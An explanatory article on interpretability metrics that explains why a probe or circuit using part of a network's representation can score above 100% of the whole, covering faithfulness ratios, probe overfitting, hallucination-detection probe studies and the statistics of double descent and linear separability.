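# When small probes beat full representations, and what that means for faithfulness metrics

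## How can part of a representation score higher than the whole?

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its activations, which it passes on. Researchers who want to know what a network has computed by a given layer, or which of its parts do a particular job, often compare a part with the whole. They train a simple classifier on all of a layer's activations and then on a few of them, or they switch off most of the network and measure how well the rest performs. They commonly report the part's score as a percentage of the whole's. This percentage can exceed 100 even though the whole contains the part, and what that means depends on how the researcher set up the comparison.

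### Representations, features and probes

The representation of an input is the vector of activations at one chosen layer. Its coordinates are called features, and researchers can choose which coordinates to use. The simplest features are the neurons, the network's own units. Principal components are weighted sums of neurons, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active "latents" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each latent stands for something a person can name. Below, p is the number of features in the full representation, k is the number in a subset, and n is the number of labelled training examples.

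A probe is a simple model trained on activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is toxic. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and a constant, and turn the sum into a probability. A good score shows that a linear readout can recover the property at that layer, but not how the model came to represent it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls probes diagnostic rather than mechanistic. A full probe receives all p features and a small probe only k of them. Many studies score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

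Training a probe means finding the weights that best fit the n labelled examples. The training error is the error on those same examples, and it understates the probe's error on new inputs because the weights were chosen to fit them. The test error is the error on examples not used in the fitting. It estimates the probe's error on new inputs, but the estimate is rough if the test set is small. With 100 test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about four percentage points in either direction.

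A probe overfits when its weights fit accidents of the training sample. For example, one neuron might by chance be highly active on most of the toxic sentences in that sample. A probe that relies on that neuron will do well in training and noticeably worse on the test.

Cross-validation is a way to test a probe when labelled examples are scarce. The researcher divides the examples into, say, five portions, trains a probe on four, tests it on the fifth, repeats this until each portion has been used once for testing, and averages the five scores. No probe is tested on examples it was trained on. But if the researcher chose the k features by looking at all the examples before dividing them, the test portions have already influenced the probe.

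### Circuits and the faithfulness ratio

The other kind of part is a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) treats a language model as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry the output of one operation to the next. A circuit is a subgraph thought to carry out some behaviour, and its complement is the rest of the graph. A circuit can't run by itself because its nodes need inputs from the complement, so the researcher replaces the missing components' outputs with reference values. This replacement is called ablation.

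Zero is an obvious but often poor substitute for a component's output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This keeps what is the same across those inputs and removes what varies. They tested the small language model GPT-2 on sentences in which two people, say Mary and John, go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone. The model had to supply the last word, which here is Mary. They measured how much higher the model's raw score (logit) was for the right name than for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 for the whole model. A circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information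 between words, came within 0.46 of that, or 87% of the model's performance.

That 87% takes zero as its starting point. But a model with everything ablated may still lean towards the right answer, and a circuit should get no credit for the lean. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore subtract it:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the performance measure averaged over a dataset, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated. The empty circuit's score counts as 0% and the full model's as 100%.

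In an invented example, a model gives "are" a logit 4.0 higher than "is" after "The keys on the table". With everything ablated the gap is 0.5, and with only the circuit intact it is 3.3. Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5, or 80%. The formula has no cap at 100%, so a circuit that produced a gap of 4.35 on its own would score 110%. The ratio also applies to probes. With a floor of 0.5, a small probe at AUROC 0.83 and a full probe at 0.80 give 0.33 / 0.30, which is also 110%.

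Whether a faithfulness score of 110% is better than 100% depends on what the researcher wants to find. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for two purposes. Some want to find the components that help with a task, so a higher score is better. Others want to find every component that affects the behaviour, whether helpful or harmful, so 110% is as far off as 90%. Shi and colleagues' example distance, the absolute difference between the circuit's score and the model's, suits the second purpose because it counts overshooting and undershooting equally.

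A faithful circuit may still omit a good deal. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, each able to produce the answer alone. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness but have half the explanation. Completeness tests for such omissions. Marks and colleagues measure it by ablating the circuit, keeping its complement and applying the same ratio. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and an ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. In the keys example, a complement that produced a gap of 0.85 would score 0.35 / 3.5, or 10%. In the parallel case, the complement would score 100%, which would reveal the omission.

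Wang and colleagues had proposed a harder test, in which the circuit and the model should remain similar after the researcher removes any set of the circuit's components from both. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so in practice researchers test only a sample, and the result depends heavily on which sets they choose. With random sets, their circuit appeared complete, but a step-by-step search for the worst set found a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the model's original score. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) cites the risk of sampling too few sets as a reason to prefer the plain removal test.

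### Refitted readouts, frozen readouts and ablated models

Studies that report a part's score against a whole's follow one of three designs, and the percentages look the same on the page.

Refitting the readout means training a new probe on the subset. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied false answers in four language models given medical questions. They trained a linear probe, with a penalty on large weights, on a full layer's activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They scored it by AUROC under five-fold cross-validation. They then chose k neurons, either at random or by how well each one separated true from false answers on its own, and trained a new probe on only those neurons. With 500 random neurons, the new probe did at least as well as the full-layer probe in all four models.

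With a frozen readout, the researcher trains one probe on the whole and then applies it, weights unchanged, to whatever the part produces. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, did this with ESM2, a language model for protein sequences. They trained a probe on the model's final-layer output to recognise members of a protein family. They next rebuilt that output from a small set of latents, using a relative of the SAE that imitates the layers' computations, and gave the rebuilt vector to the probe. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, averaged 0.92 on the original output and 0.73 on the circuit's, a recovery of 79%. (The search for a circuit could stop once it reached 70% of the original performance, so the figure partly reflects the stopping rule.)

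The remaining design uses no probe. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and looks at the model's own output, as Wang and colleagues and Marks and colleagues did. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used this design in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They selected neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B on 300 pairs of sentences that tested subject-verb agreement, and measured the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. Around 200 neurons brought faithfulness close to 1 and completeness close to 0.

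Palit and colleagues have evidence that the parts of a representation that matter to a fixed probe can be almost entirely different from those that matter to the model's own output. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, they ablated features that contributed to a toxicity probe's score but not to the model's next word. The probe's average raw score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next word never changed. When they ablated the features that contributed only to the next word, the word changed every time and the probe's score stayed at 101.8. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in a quarter of cases. Even so, a part that is nearly sufficient for a fixed probe may be nearly useless for the model's output.

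### Why the best full probe cannot lose

Now suppose that labelled examples were unlimited, so that training found the best weights for all possible inputs and not merely for a sample. Take any subset of k features and the best linear probe on it. Build a full probe that copies those k weights and gives the other p − k features a weight of zero. Its predictions are identical, and so is its score. The best full probe is at least as good as this one, since this one was among the candidates. If L*(S) stands for the lowest expected loss that any linear probe can reach with feature set S, then

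L*(all p features) ≤ L*(any k of them).

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalize the idea in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They fix a family of permitted predictors and define the usable information in an input as the drop in the best achievable loss when that input is available. They require that the family allow predictors to ignore the input, a property they call optional ignorance. Many models can do this by setting weights to zero. This requirement ensures that usable information is never negative. Their proof compares having an input with having none, but the same reasoning applies to going from k features to p.

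The conclusion does not depend on linear probes. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (2012) analyzes the ideal classifier for yes/no features. Suppose that, of every 1,000 examples, 50 share a certain combination of feature values, and 30 of those are positive and 20 negative. The best guess for the group is "positive", which makes 20 errors. Adding another feature splits the group in two. If one part has 25 positives and 5 negatives and the other has 5 positives and 15 negatives, the best guesses make 5 + 5 = 10 errors. If the feature is worthless, and the parts have 18 positives and 12 negatives and 12 positives and 8 negatives, the best guesses still make 12 + 8 = 20 errors. No split can raise the total above 20, because the classifier can always guess "positive" for both parts.

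This works because one set of features contains the other. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) builds in this containment. Researchers often test whether a representation adds anything to a simpler baseline by probing each separately and subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's. That difference can be negative because either may contain information the other lacks. *Conditional probing* instead probes the baseline joined to the representation and compares the result with the baseline joined to a block of zeros. With ideal probes, this difference cannot be negative.

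The inequality holds only under four conditions. Both probes must be scored on the same population of inputs. "Best" must be defined by the measure used to compare them, because the probe with the lowest loss may not have the highest AUROC. The training method must search for the best weights. A probe that sets each weight to the difference between the two classes' averages doesn't do this, so it can't learn to give a noisy feature zero weight and may get worse with more features, however much data there is. Finally, the part must be a subset of the whole. Xu and colleagues stress that computation can create usable information, as decrypting a coded message does. An SAE's latents are a nonlinear function of the neurons, so a linear probe on ten latents may beat one on all the neurons without violating the inequality, which only limits it relative to a probe on all the latents.

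Where the conditions hold, the part contains no information that the whole lacks, so a refitted small probe that scores higher must do so for another reason. One possible reason is estimation error. Real probes learn p weights from n examples, and errors in the weights of unhelpful features can lower the score more than the helpful features raise it. Statisticians have long known this pattern, in which error falls and then rises as features are added, as the peaking phenomenon or Hughes paradox. Another possible reason is selection. A researcher who tries 200 subsets and reports the best compares the highest of 200 noisy scores with a single noisy score for the full probe. The test data may also be too few to settle a small difference, or may differ from the training data in a way that happens to favor the subset.

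### Where the argument stops

The argument about subsets of features applies to a frozen readout only in the narrowest case, where the researcher replaces some of the probe's inputs with constants. The result is still a linear probe on all p features, so an optimal full probe cannot score lower, although a full probe with weights learned from limited data can. More often, the circuit is further upstream, as in the work of Tsui and colleagues, and the probe receives a vector of the usual length with different values. The argument doesn't apply there because no features have been removed. The rebuilt vector might lie further along the probe's direction than the original did, or contain less of whatever caused the probe's errors, and then the part would outscore the whole even with unlimited data.

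The argument that the whole should score at least as high as any part does not apply to a model judged by its own output, because it assumes an optimiser that could have turned off the unhelpful pieces to improve the measured task. A language model is trained to predict text of every kind, not to widen the gap between two names in one type of sentence. Wang and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 that push against the correct name, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes, and ablating them raised the score. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) likewise warns that a faithful circuit may lack important components, including ones that lower performance. In the keys example, ablating a single component that contributes −0.35 to the gap and keeping everything else would give a "circuit" that reaches 4.35 against the model's 4.0, a score of about 110% without any probe or estimation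 error.

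## Has a small probe really beaten the full representation?

Vankadaru and colleagues' study of false medical answers is the clearest recent case of a small refitted probe outscoring a full one. Three of their four language models, BioMistral, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, are general 7-billion-parameter models trained further on medical text. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a general chat model. Each model answered about 21,000 questions from four medical question sets, and the researchers labelled every answer as correct or hallucinated, here meaning factually wrong. The share of wrong answers ranged from 21% for Llama to 57% for PMC-LLaMA.

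The probes predicted these labels from the neurons of a single layer, which has 14,336 neurons in BioMistral and Llama and 11,008 in the other two models. Under five-fold cross-validation, each probe learned from four fifths of the examples, or slightly under 17,000.

| Model | Neurons (p) | Training examples (n) | p/n | AUROC, full layer | AUROC, 500 random neurons | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
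| BioMistral-7B | 14,336 | 16,806 | 0.85 | 0.769 | 0.807 | 114% |
| Meditron-7B | 11,008 | 16,730 | 0.66 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 102% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 11,008 | 16,574 | 0.66 | 0.739 | 0.763 | 110% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14,336 | 16,935 | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.859 | 114% |

The AUROCs come from the paper. The p/n and faithfulness columns are calculated here from its figures, with a floor of 0.5. For BioMistral, faithfulness is (0.807 − 0.5) / (0.769 − 0.5) = 0.307 / 0.269, or 114%.

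The result does not depend on using exactly 500 neurons. When Vankadaru and colleagues varied k, the score peaked between 300 and 750 neurons, which is 2% to 7% of the layer, and then declined as they added more. The small probe's lead over the full layer also looks too large to be noise in three of the four models. When they repeatedly resampled the examples, the 95% intervals for the AUROC of their best small probe extended about 0.006 in either direction. The gaps between the random neurons and the full layer were 0.038, 0.024 and 0.044 for BioMistral, PMC-LLaMA and Llama. Meditron's gap was only 0.007, so that model is better treated as a tie. An interval for the gap itself would be a better guide, since both probes are tested on the same questions, but the paper doesn't give one.

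The 500 neurons were drawn at random, without using the labels, so on average they are no better than the thousands left out, and the small probe's gain cannot come from having found special ones. A single lucky draw can't explain it either, because the curve for random neurons is an average over draws. If a researcher had used the labels to pick the neurons that best separate right answers from wrong ones, the small probe might have won because those neurons matter or because the selection used some of the test examples. Selection made little difference at this size. The neurons with the best individual AUROCs beat the random ones by less than 0.01 in every model, and had a clear lead only when the probe received fewer than about 50 neurons.

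### How strong was the full-layer probe?

The two models with 0.85 neurons per training example both come out at 114%, and the two with 0.66 at 102% and 110%. We would expect this pattern if a probe's weights become less reliable as the number of features per example grows. But the evidence is weak, because there are only four models, the ratio takes only two values, and both models with the lower ratio descend from early Llama models. Those two, Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, also differ by eight percentage points despite having the same ratio, which is most of the spread in the table.

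The strength of the penalty on large weights may matter as much as the ratio, but Vankadaru and colleagues do not state it. They say only that they rescaled every neuron to the same mean and variance, then fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, a common tool for fitting such probes, defaults to an L2 penalty with C = 1, where C is the inverse of the penalty's strength. If the researchers kept that default, they never adjusted the penalty to a probe with 14,336 weights, which can make the probe less accurate. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained probes for image models on deliberately mislabelled examples. Small probes beat the full probe with C = 1 by up to 36 percentage points of accuracy, but lost to a full probe with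 a tuned penalty in every noisy setting.

The medical study also contains a better full probe. In an appendix, Vankadaru and colleagues trained a logistic regression on all the neurons with an L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. This probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, depending on the model, and scored 0.804 on BioMistral, 0.800 on Meditron, 0.766 on PMC-LLaMA and 0.854 on Llama. The 500 random neurons reach 101%, 96%, 99% and 101% of these scores. So the random neurons beat one way of reading the full representation, by a wide margin in three models, but roughly tied with a full probe that used a different penalty.

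An even smaller probe makes the same point. The first principal component alone gave an AUROC of 0.773 in BioMistral and 0.763 in PMC-LLaMA. Both are above the full-layer scores of 0.769 and 0.739. A principal component is a weighted sum of neurons, so the full-layer probe could have reproduced this one-feature probe exactly by adopting the same weights. Training did not find them, or anything as good. (In Meditron and Llama the single component fell short of the full layer.)

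The choice of layer may also have slightly favored the small probe. The researchers fitted probes at every layer and reported the best layer for each model. The scores in that search match those of the selected-neuron probe, so the researchers appear to have chosen the layer where a small probe did best. The full probe might have scored higher at a different layer.

### What the medical probes may have been reading

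The four question sets differ greatly in difficulty. On PubMedQA-artificial, a large set of automatically generated questions about research abstracts, the models were wrong 2% to 7% of the time. On MedQA, which comes from medical board exams, they were wrong 29% to 75% of the time. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled all four sets, so a probe could do well by recognising which set a question came from.

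The paper's counts can be used to calculate how well a detector would do if it knew only the question set and ranked each answer by that set's error rate. Its AUROC would be about 0.72 for BioMistral, 0.77 for Meditron, 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA and 0.67 for Llama. For PMC-LLaMA, this is higher than the full-layer probe's 0.739 and almost as high as the random neurons' 0.763. Results within single question sets are consistent with this. PMC-LLaMA's detector reached only 0.600 when the researchers trained and tested it on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and 0.586 on MedQA. These two sets supply almost three quarters of the examples. Llama's detector did much better on them, at 0.859 and 0.785.

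This changes what the small probe's win means, but the win stands because the full probe had the same opportunity to recognise the question sets. The difference in format between multiple-choice exam questions and yes/no questions about abstracts probably affects a large share of a layer's neurons, so it is unsurprising that 500 random ones can detect it. The faithfulness percentages also depend heavily on the choice of floor. Replacing the 0.5 floor with the question-set detector's score raises Llama's faithfulness from 114% to about 130% and BioMistral's to about 175%. PMC-LLaMA's can no longer be interpreted, because its full-layer probe scores below the new floor.

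### Neurons against the residual stream

A second study, *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, September 2026), compared probes on neurons with probes on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds its output to. The study used three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Qwen and Llama 3) and general factual questions that the models answered in their own words. As in the medical study, the probe had to predict from the last token of the prompt whether the answer would be false.

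They ranked the neurons of all layers by how much each one's effect on the residual stream differed, on average, between true and false answers. They then gave a linear probe as many top-ranked neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, which is several thousand. On the 8,000 examples they had assembled for ranking, with each ranking tested on a held-out third, these neurons beat the final layer's residual stream in all three models. Randomly drawn neurons did better still:

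| Features given to a linear probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, final layer | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |
| Selected neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons (average of 50 draws) | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |

With a floor of 0.5, the random neurons would score between 111% and 114%, much like those in the medical study. But the neurons here are not part of the residual stream. They come from every layer, while the final residual stream holds only the sum of what all the layers have added. Many different patterns of neuron activity can produce the same sum, so the neurons may contain information that the stream has lost. A score above 100% would therefore be possible here even with unlimited training data, so it isn't evidence that the full probe was badly fitted.

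The same paper does compare a part with its whole. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Derogar Odolou and colleagues gave the probe increasing numbers of neurons from the top of the ranking, so each set contained all the smaller ones. They trained on nearly 10,000 questions and tested on about as many others. The best curves peaked at 512 neurons for Mistral and 256 for Qwen and Llama 3. This resembles the medical result but is milder, since the curves mostly levelled off after the first few hundred neurons. The peaks also make the small sets look a little better than they are, because the researchers picked them from the test scores after trying many set sizes and four limits on how deep in the model the neurons could lie.

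On TriviaQA, a linear probe on just 16 selected neurons also beat one on the whole final-layer residual stream, but the full linear probe was again a weak baseline. Replacing it with a small neural network raised the residual stream's AUROC from 0.762 to 0.826 for Mistral, from 0.720 to 0.839 for Qwen and from 0.749 to 0.820 for Llama 3. With the same kind of network, the selected neurons scored 0.843, 0.833 and 0.830, so they kept a small lead for Mistral and Llama 3 but fell slightly behind for Qwen. Some of the improvement from switching to neural networks may come from feature scaling. The authors rescaled the features for the neural networks but not for the linear probes, which all used the default L2 penalty (C = 1). This penalizes features with numerically small values more heavily, because they need larger weights to have the same effect.

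The final layer was also not the best place to read the residual stream. When the authors instead read it from the layer that had done best on their ranking examples, and drew neurons only from that layer and earlier ones, the neurons led by 0.002 to 0.010 on TriviaQA.

### Earlier rankings of neurons

Researchers had been comparing small sets of neurons with full representations for years before these studies, and mostly found that the small sets came close. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) examined translation and language models built on LSTMs, the standard networks for text before transformers. They trained a linear probe on all the neurons to predict properties such as a word's part of speech, then ranked the neurons by the size of their weights in the probe. For English parts of speech in the translation model, the full probe was right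 93.5% of the time. When they kept this probe but set all but the top 20% of neurons to zero, accuracy fell to 84.1%. A new probe trained on the same 20% reached 91.2%. With the top 10%, accuracy was 69.8% with the original probe and 89.1% with a new one. Retraining therefore recovered most of the lost accuracy, but no small set beat the full probe.

Two years later, much of the group studied BERT and XLNet, transformer models with 9,984 neurons each across all their layers. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) grouped neurons whose activations rose and fell together, without using labels, and kept one random neuron from each group. This let them discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without lowering the average accuracy of probes on the rest. When they instead chose neurons for a particular task, between 10 and 750 were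 enough to keep at least 97% of the full probe's performance. The smallest sets came from tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, where the researchers had first trained the whole model on the task. That training probably concentrated the relevant information in a few neurons.

Small probes were more accurate than full ones in 4 of the 16 comparisons in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020). The comparisons covered four word-labelling tasks in four models, including BERT and XLNet. In each one, the researchers enlarged a small set of neurons until a new probe came within half a percentage point of the full probe's accuracy, which took between 4% and 33% of the neurons. The largest gain was in XLNet, where 400 neurons labelled parts of speech with 96.49% accuracy, against 96.13% for all 9,984. Because the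 search stopped once a set reached the half-point threshold, a somewhat larger set might have produced a larger gain.

Even so, these margins are much smaller than those in the medical study, which may be partly because the probes had more labelled examples to learn from. Durrani and colleagues trained their part-of-speech probes on 36,557 sentences in which every word was a labelled example, so they had many times more examples than neurons. The medical study had fewer than two training examples per neuron.

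## Why can adding features make a probe worse?

An extra feature improves a probe only if the information it carries outweighs the error in its estimated weight. This trade-off has an exact formula for least-squares regression, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the training examples. *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?* (Breiman and Freedman, 1983) derives the formula for regressions with fewer variables than data points, and *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) extends it to any number of variables. Most probes predict a class rather than a number, but the trade-off is easiest to see in regression.

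### The cost of a weight

Suppose a researcher wants to predict a number, such as the toxicity rating people give a sentence. The rating is a weighted sum of p features plus random noise with variance σ². The features are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. A feature with weight w adds w² to the variance of the ratings, and the sum of these contributions is the signal variance. The researcher keeps k of the features and fits a least-squares probe to n examples, where k is less than n − 1.

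The omitted features act as extra noise. They are independent of the kept ones, so no choice of weights can make up for their absence. If their signal variance is s, a k-feature probe has an average squared error of σ² + s even with perfect weights.

Least squares estimates a feature's weight from the part of that feature's variation that the other k − 1 kept features cannot reproduce in the training sample. If Q is the sum of squares of that part, the expected squared error of the weight is (σ² + s)/Q, so the weight is very unreliable when Q is small. Fitting the feature's n training values with the other k − 1 features uses up k − 1 of their n degrees of freedom, so Q follows a chi-square distribution with n − k + 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom has mean 1/(d − 2), so the mean of 1/Q is 1/(n − k − 1).

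On a new input, the probe multiplies each weight, error included, by the feature's value. The values are independent and have an average square of 1, so the k errors add up to k(σ² + s)/(n − k − 1). Adding the error that remains with perfect weights gives

test error = (σ² + s) × (1 + k/(n − k − 1)) = (σ² + s) × (n − 1)/(n − k − 1).

Adding features lowers s but raises the fraction. The fraction depends only on the number of features, so a worthless feature raises it as much as a good one. Comparing the error at k with the error at k + 1 shows that a new feature helps if it explains more than 1/(n − k − 1) of the variance that a perfect probe on the existing k features would leave unexplained.

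Breiman and Freedman concluded that the best number of variables is a small fraction of the number of data points. They also showed that the S_p criterion, a rule for choosing that number, becomes optimal as the pool of variables grows.

### An example with 200 features

Suppose there are p = 200 features, and the signal and the noise each have a variance of 1, so the labels have a variance of 2. Twenty features carry 0.9 of the signal variance, and the other 180 share the remaining 0.1 equally. R² is the share of the label variance that a probe explains on new inputs, so it equals 1 minus half the test error. A probe that always guesses the average has an R² of 0, and a probe that does worse has a negative R².

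With 500 examples, the full probe leaves out no signal, so s = 0. Its test error is 1 × 499/299 = 1.669, and its R² is 1 − 1.669/2 = 0.1656. For the 20-feature probe, s = 0.1. Its test error is 1.1 × 499/479 = 1.146, and its R² is 1 − 1.146/2 = 0.4270, which is 258% of the full probe's R² (0.4270/0.1656). The same steps for other numbers of examples give the rest of the table.

| Examples (n) | Error, all 200 features | R² | Error, 20 features | R² | Ratio of R² |
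|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 499/299 = 1.669 | 0.1656 | 1.1 × 499/479 = 1.146 | 0.4270 | 258% |
| 1,000 | 999/799 = 1.250 | 0.3748 | 1.1 × 999/979 = 1.122 | 0.4388 | 117% |
| 2,001 | 2,000/1,800 = 1.111 | 0.4444 | 1.1 × 2,000/1,980 = 1.111 | 0.4444 | 100% |
| 5,000 | 4,999/4,799 = 1.042 | 0.4792 | 1.1 × 4,999/4,979 = 1.104 | 0.4478 | 93% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.45 | 90% |

The ratio falls from 258% to 90% although the 20 features contain the same information throughout. The small probe's R² hardly moves, from 0.43 to 0.45, while the full probe's triples. Almost all of the change in the percentage therefore comes from its denominator. (Against the 0.5 that a perfect full probe would reach, the small probe would score 85% at n = 500.)

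The ratio becomes meaningless as the full probe's R² approaches zero. With 420 examples, the full probe's R² is 0.043 and the ratio is 974%. With 401 examples, the R² is exactly zero, and with fewer it is negative.

The rule for a single feature explains why the 180 weak features hurt the probe with 500 examples but help it with 5,000. With 500 examples and the 20 strong features already in the probe, a new feature must account for at least 1/479 of the unexplained variance, or 0.21%, to help. Each weak feature accounts for only about 0.05%. With 5,000 examples, the threshold falls to 0.02%, which the weak features exceed.

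The example assumes that the researcher knows which 20 features are strong. Twenty features picked at random would carry only a tenth of the signal on average. A probe trained on them with 500 examples would reach an R² of about 0.01, or 6% of the full probe's.

### How random neurons can win

That last figure seems to conflict with the study of false medical answers, where 500 random neurons beat the full layer. If features are independent and the researcher adds them in random order, the formula of Belkin and colleagues implies that the average error either rises all the way or falls all the way as k grows towards n, so no intermediate size can be best. In the 200-feature example, each added random feature lowers the average error if there are more than 401 examples and raises it if there are fewer. But in the medical study, the curves for random neurons peaked at a few hundred neurons.

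The independence assumption fails because neurons in a layer overlap heavily, so a few hundred of them can stand in for many of the others. The formula still holds if the features are normally distributed and s is redefined as the signal variance that the kept features can't predict, even indirectly. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for large n and p in which correlations between features likewise don't affect the error from estimating the weights, as long as there are fewer features than examples.

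Now suppose that the 200 features overlap so much that any 20 of them predict 0.9 of the signal. Then s is also 0.1 for a random set of 20, and every number in the table applies to it. The small probe does better at n = 500 because it loses little information and has 180 fewer weights to fit.

For BioMistral, one of the medical models, the fraction (n − 1)/(n − k − 1) is 6.8 for the full layer and 1.03 for 500 neurons. Plain least squares on the full layer would therefore have almost seven times the error of a perfect linear probe. The actual gap was much smaller, presumably because the probes were trained with a penalty on large weights.

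### The peak and the second descent

As k approaches n − 1, the fraction grows without limit. At k = n the probe has as many weights as examples, so exactly one set of weights matches every training label, noise included. Some combination of the features will usually vary little in the training sample, and matching the noise may require a very large weight on it. On new inputs that combination varies normally, so the large weight causes a large error in the prediction. In the derivation, Q has a single degree of freedom at k = n and is close to zero so often that 1/Q has no finite average. Belkin and colleagues prove that the expected error is infinite for k from n − 1 to n + 1.

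With still more features, infinitely many sets of weights match the training labels exactly. The standard choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also where gradient descent ends up if the weights start at zero. For k of at least n + 2, the test error of this probe is

b × (1 − n/k) + (σ² + s) × (1 + n/(k − n − 1)),

where b is the signal variance in the kept features. The part that comes from noise now shrinks as k grows. Hastie and colleagues explain why: with more features available, the probe can match the same labels by spreading many small weights over them, and small weights do less damage on new inputs. The other part, b × (1 − n/k), grows with k for a fixed b, because n examples can determine only n of the k dimensions and the probe misses the signal in the rest. Researchers call the overall shape double descent, since the error can fall, rise to a peak near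 k = n, and fall again.

The order in which features are added determines whether the second descent ends below the error of the best small probe. Belkin and colleagues plotted a case with 100 independent features, 40 examples, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. With features added in random order, their formula gives an error of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, 25.7 with 38 and 0.67 with all 100, so the full set is the best choice. They then gave the features unequal weights and added the most useful first. The error was then 0.12 with 14 features and still 0.67 with all 100.

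So a full probe with more features than examples is not necessarily poor. Hastie and colleagues also studied features that are all noisy readings of a few underlying variables. In that case, the error can keep falling as features are added beyond the number of examples, because each new feature is another reading of the same variables. A neural network layer may be closer to this case than to a set of independent features.

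In the 200-feature example, the second descent doesn't make the full probe better than the 20-feature probe. With 100 examples, the full probe's error is 0.5 + (1 + 100/99) = 2.51, for an R² of −0.26, while the 20-feature probe has an R² of 0.31. With 150 examples, the full probe's error rises to 4.31 because the number of examples is closer to the number of features. Hastie and colleagues show that when the signal is no stronger than the noise and the features are independent, a full probe with more features than examples never beats guessing the average. They also show that a well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak.

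### Labels that any probe can fit

Classifiers run into trouble at a larger number of examples, about two per feature. Suppose a researcher labels n inputs by tossing a coin, so the features contain no information about the labels. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) counted how many of the 2ⁿ possible labellings are linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier with p weights can reproduce them without a mistake. The count is the same for any n inputs in general position, where no p of them are linearly dependent.

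Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Let C(n, p) be the number of separable labellings, and add one more input. Every labelling that was separable before remains so with at least one of the two labels for the new input. It remains so with both labels if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new input, because a tiny shift then puts the input on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point takes away one free weight, so this happens for C(n, p − 1) labellings. Hence

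C(n + 1, p) = C(n, p) + C(n, p − 1).

Applying this repeatedly, down to a single input, gives

C(n, p) = 2 × [sum of the binomial coefficients (n − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to p − 1].

With 4 inputs and 2 weights, for instance, 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings are separable. Dividing C(n, p) by 2ⁿ gives the probability that coin-toss labels are separable, which equals the chance of getting at most p − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses. This probability is exactly one half at n = 2p, and for large p it falls sharply as n passes that point. With 200 weights, it is 99.6% for 350 examples and 0.9% for 450.

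A full probe on 200 features will therefore almost certainly fit 350 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are meaningless. A 20-feature probe has practically no chance of doing so, because its chance of a perfect fit has already fallen to one half at 40 examples.

Perfect training accuracy also leaves the probe's predictions on new inputs largely undetermined. Cover calls a new input ambiguous if two boundaries can both separate the training data correctly but put the input in different classes. For 400 examples and 200 weights, by his formula, 92% of new inputs are ambiguous, averaged over all separable labellings. He points out that the formula ignores the tendency of real classes to cluster and of training methods to place the boundary in the middle of the gap, both of which help in practice.

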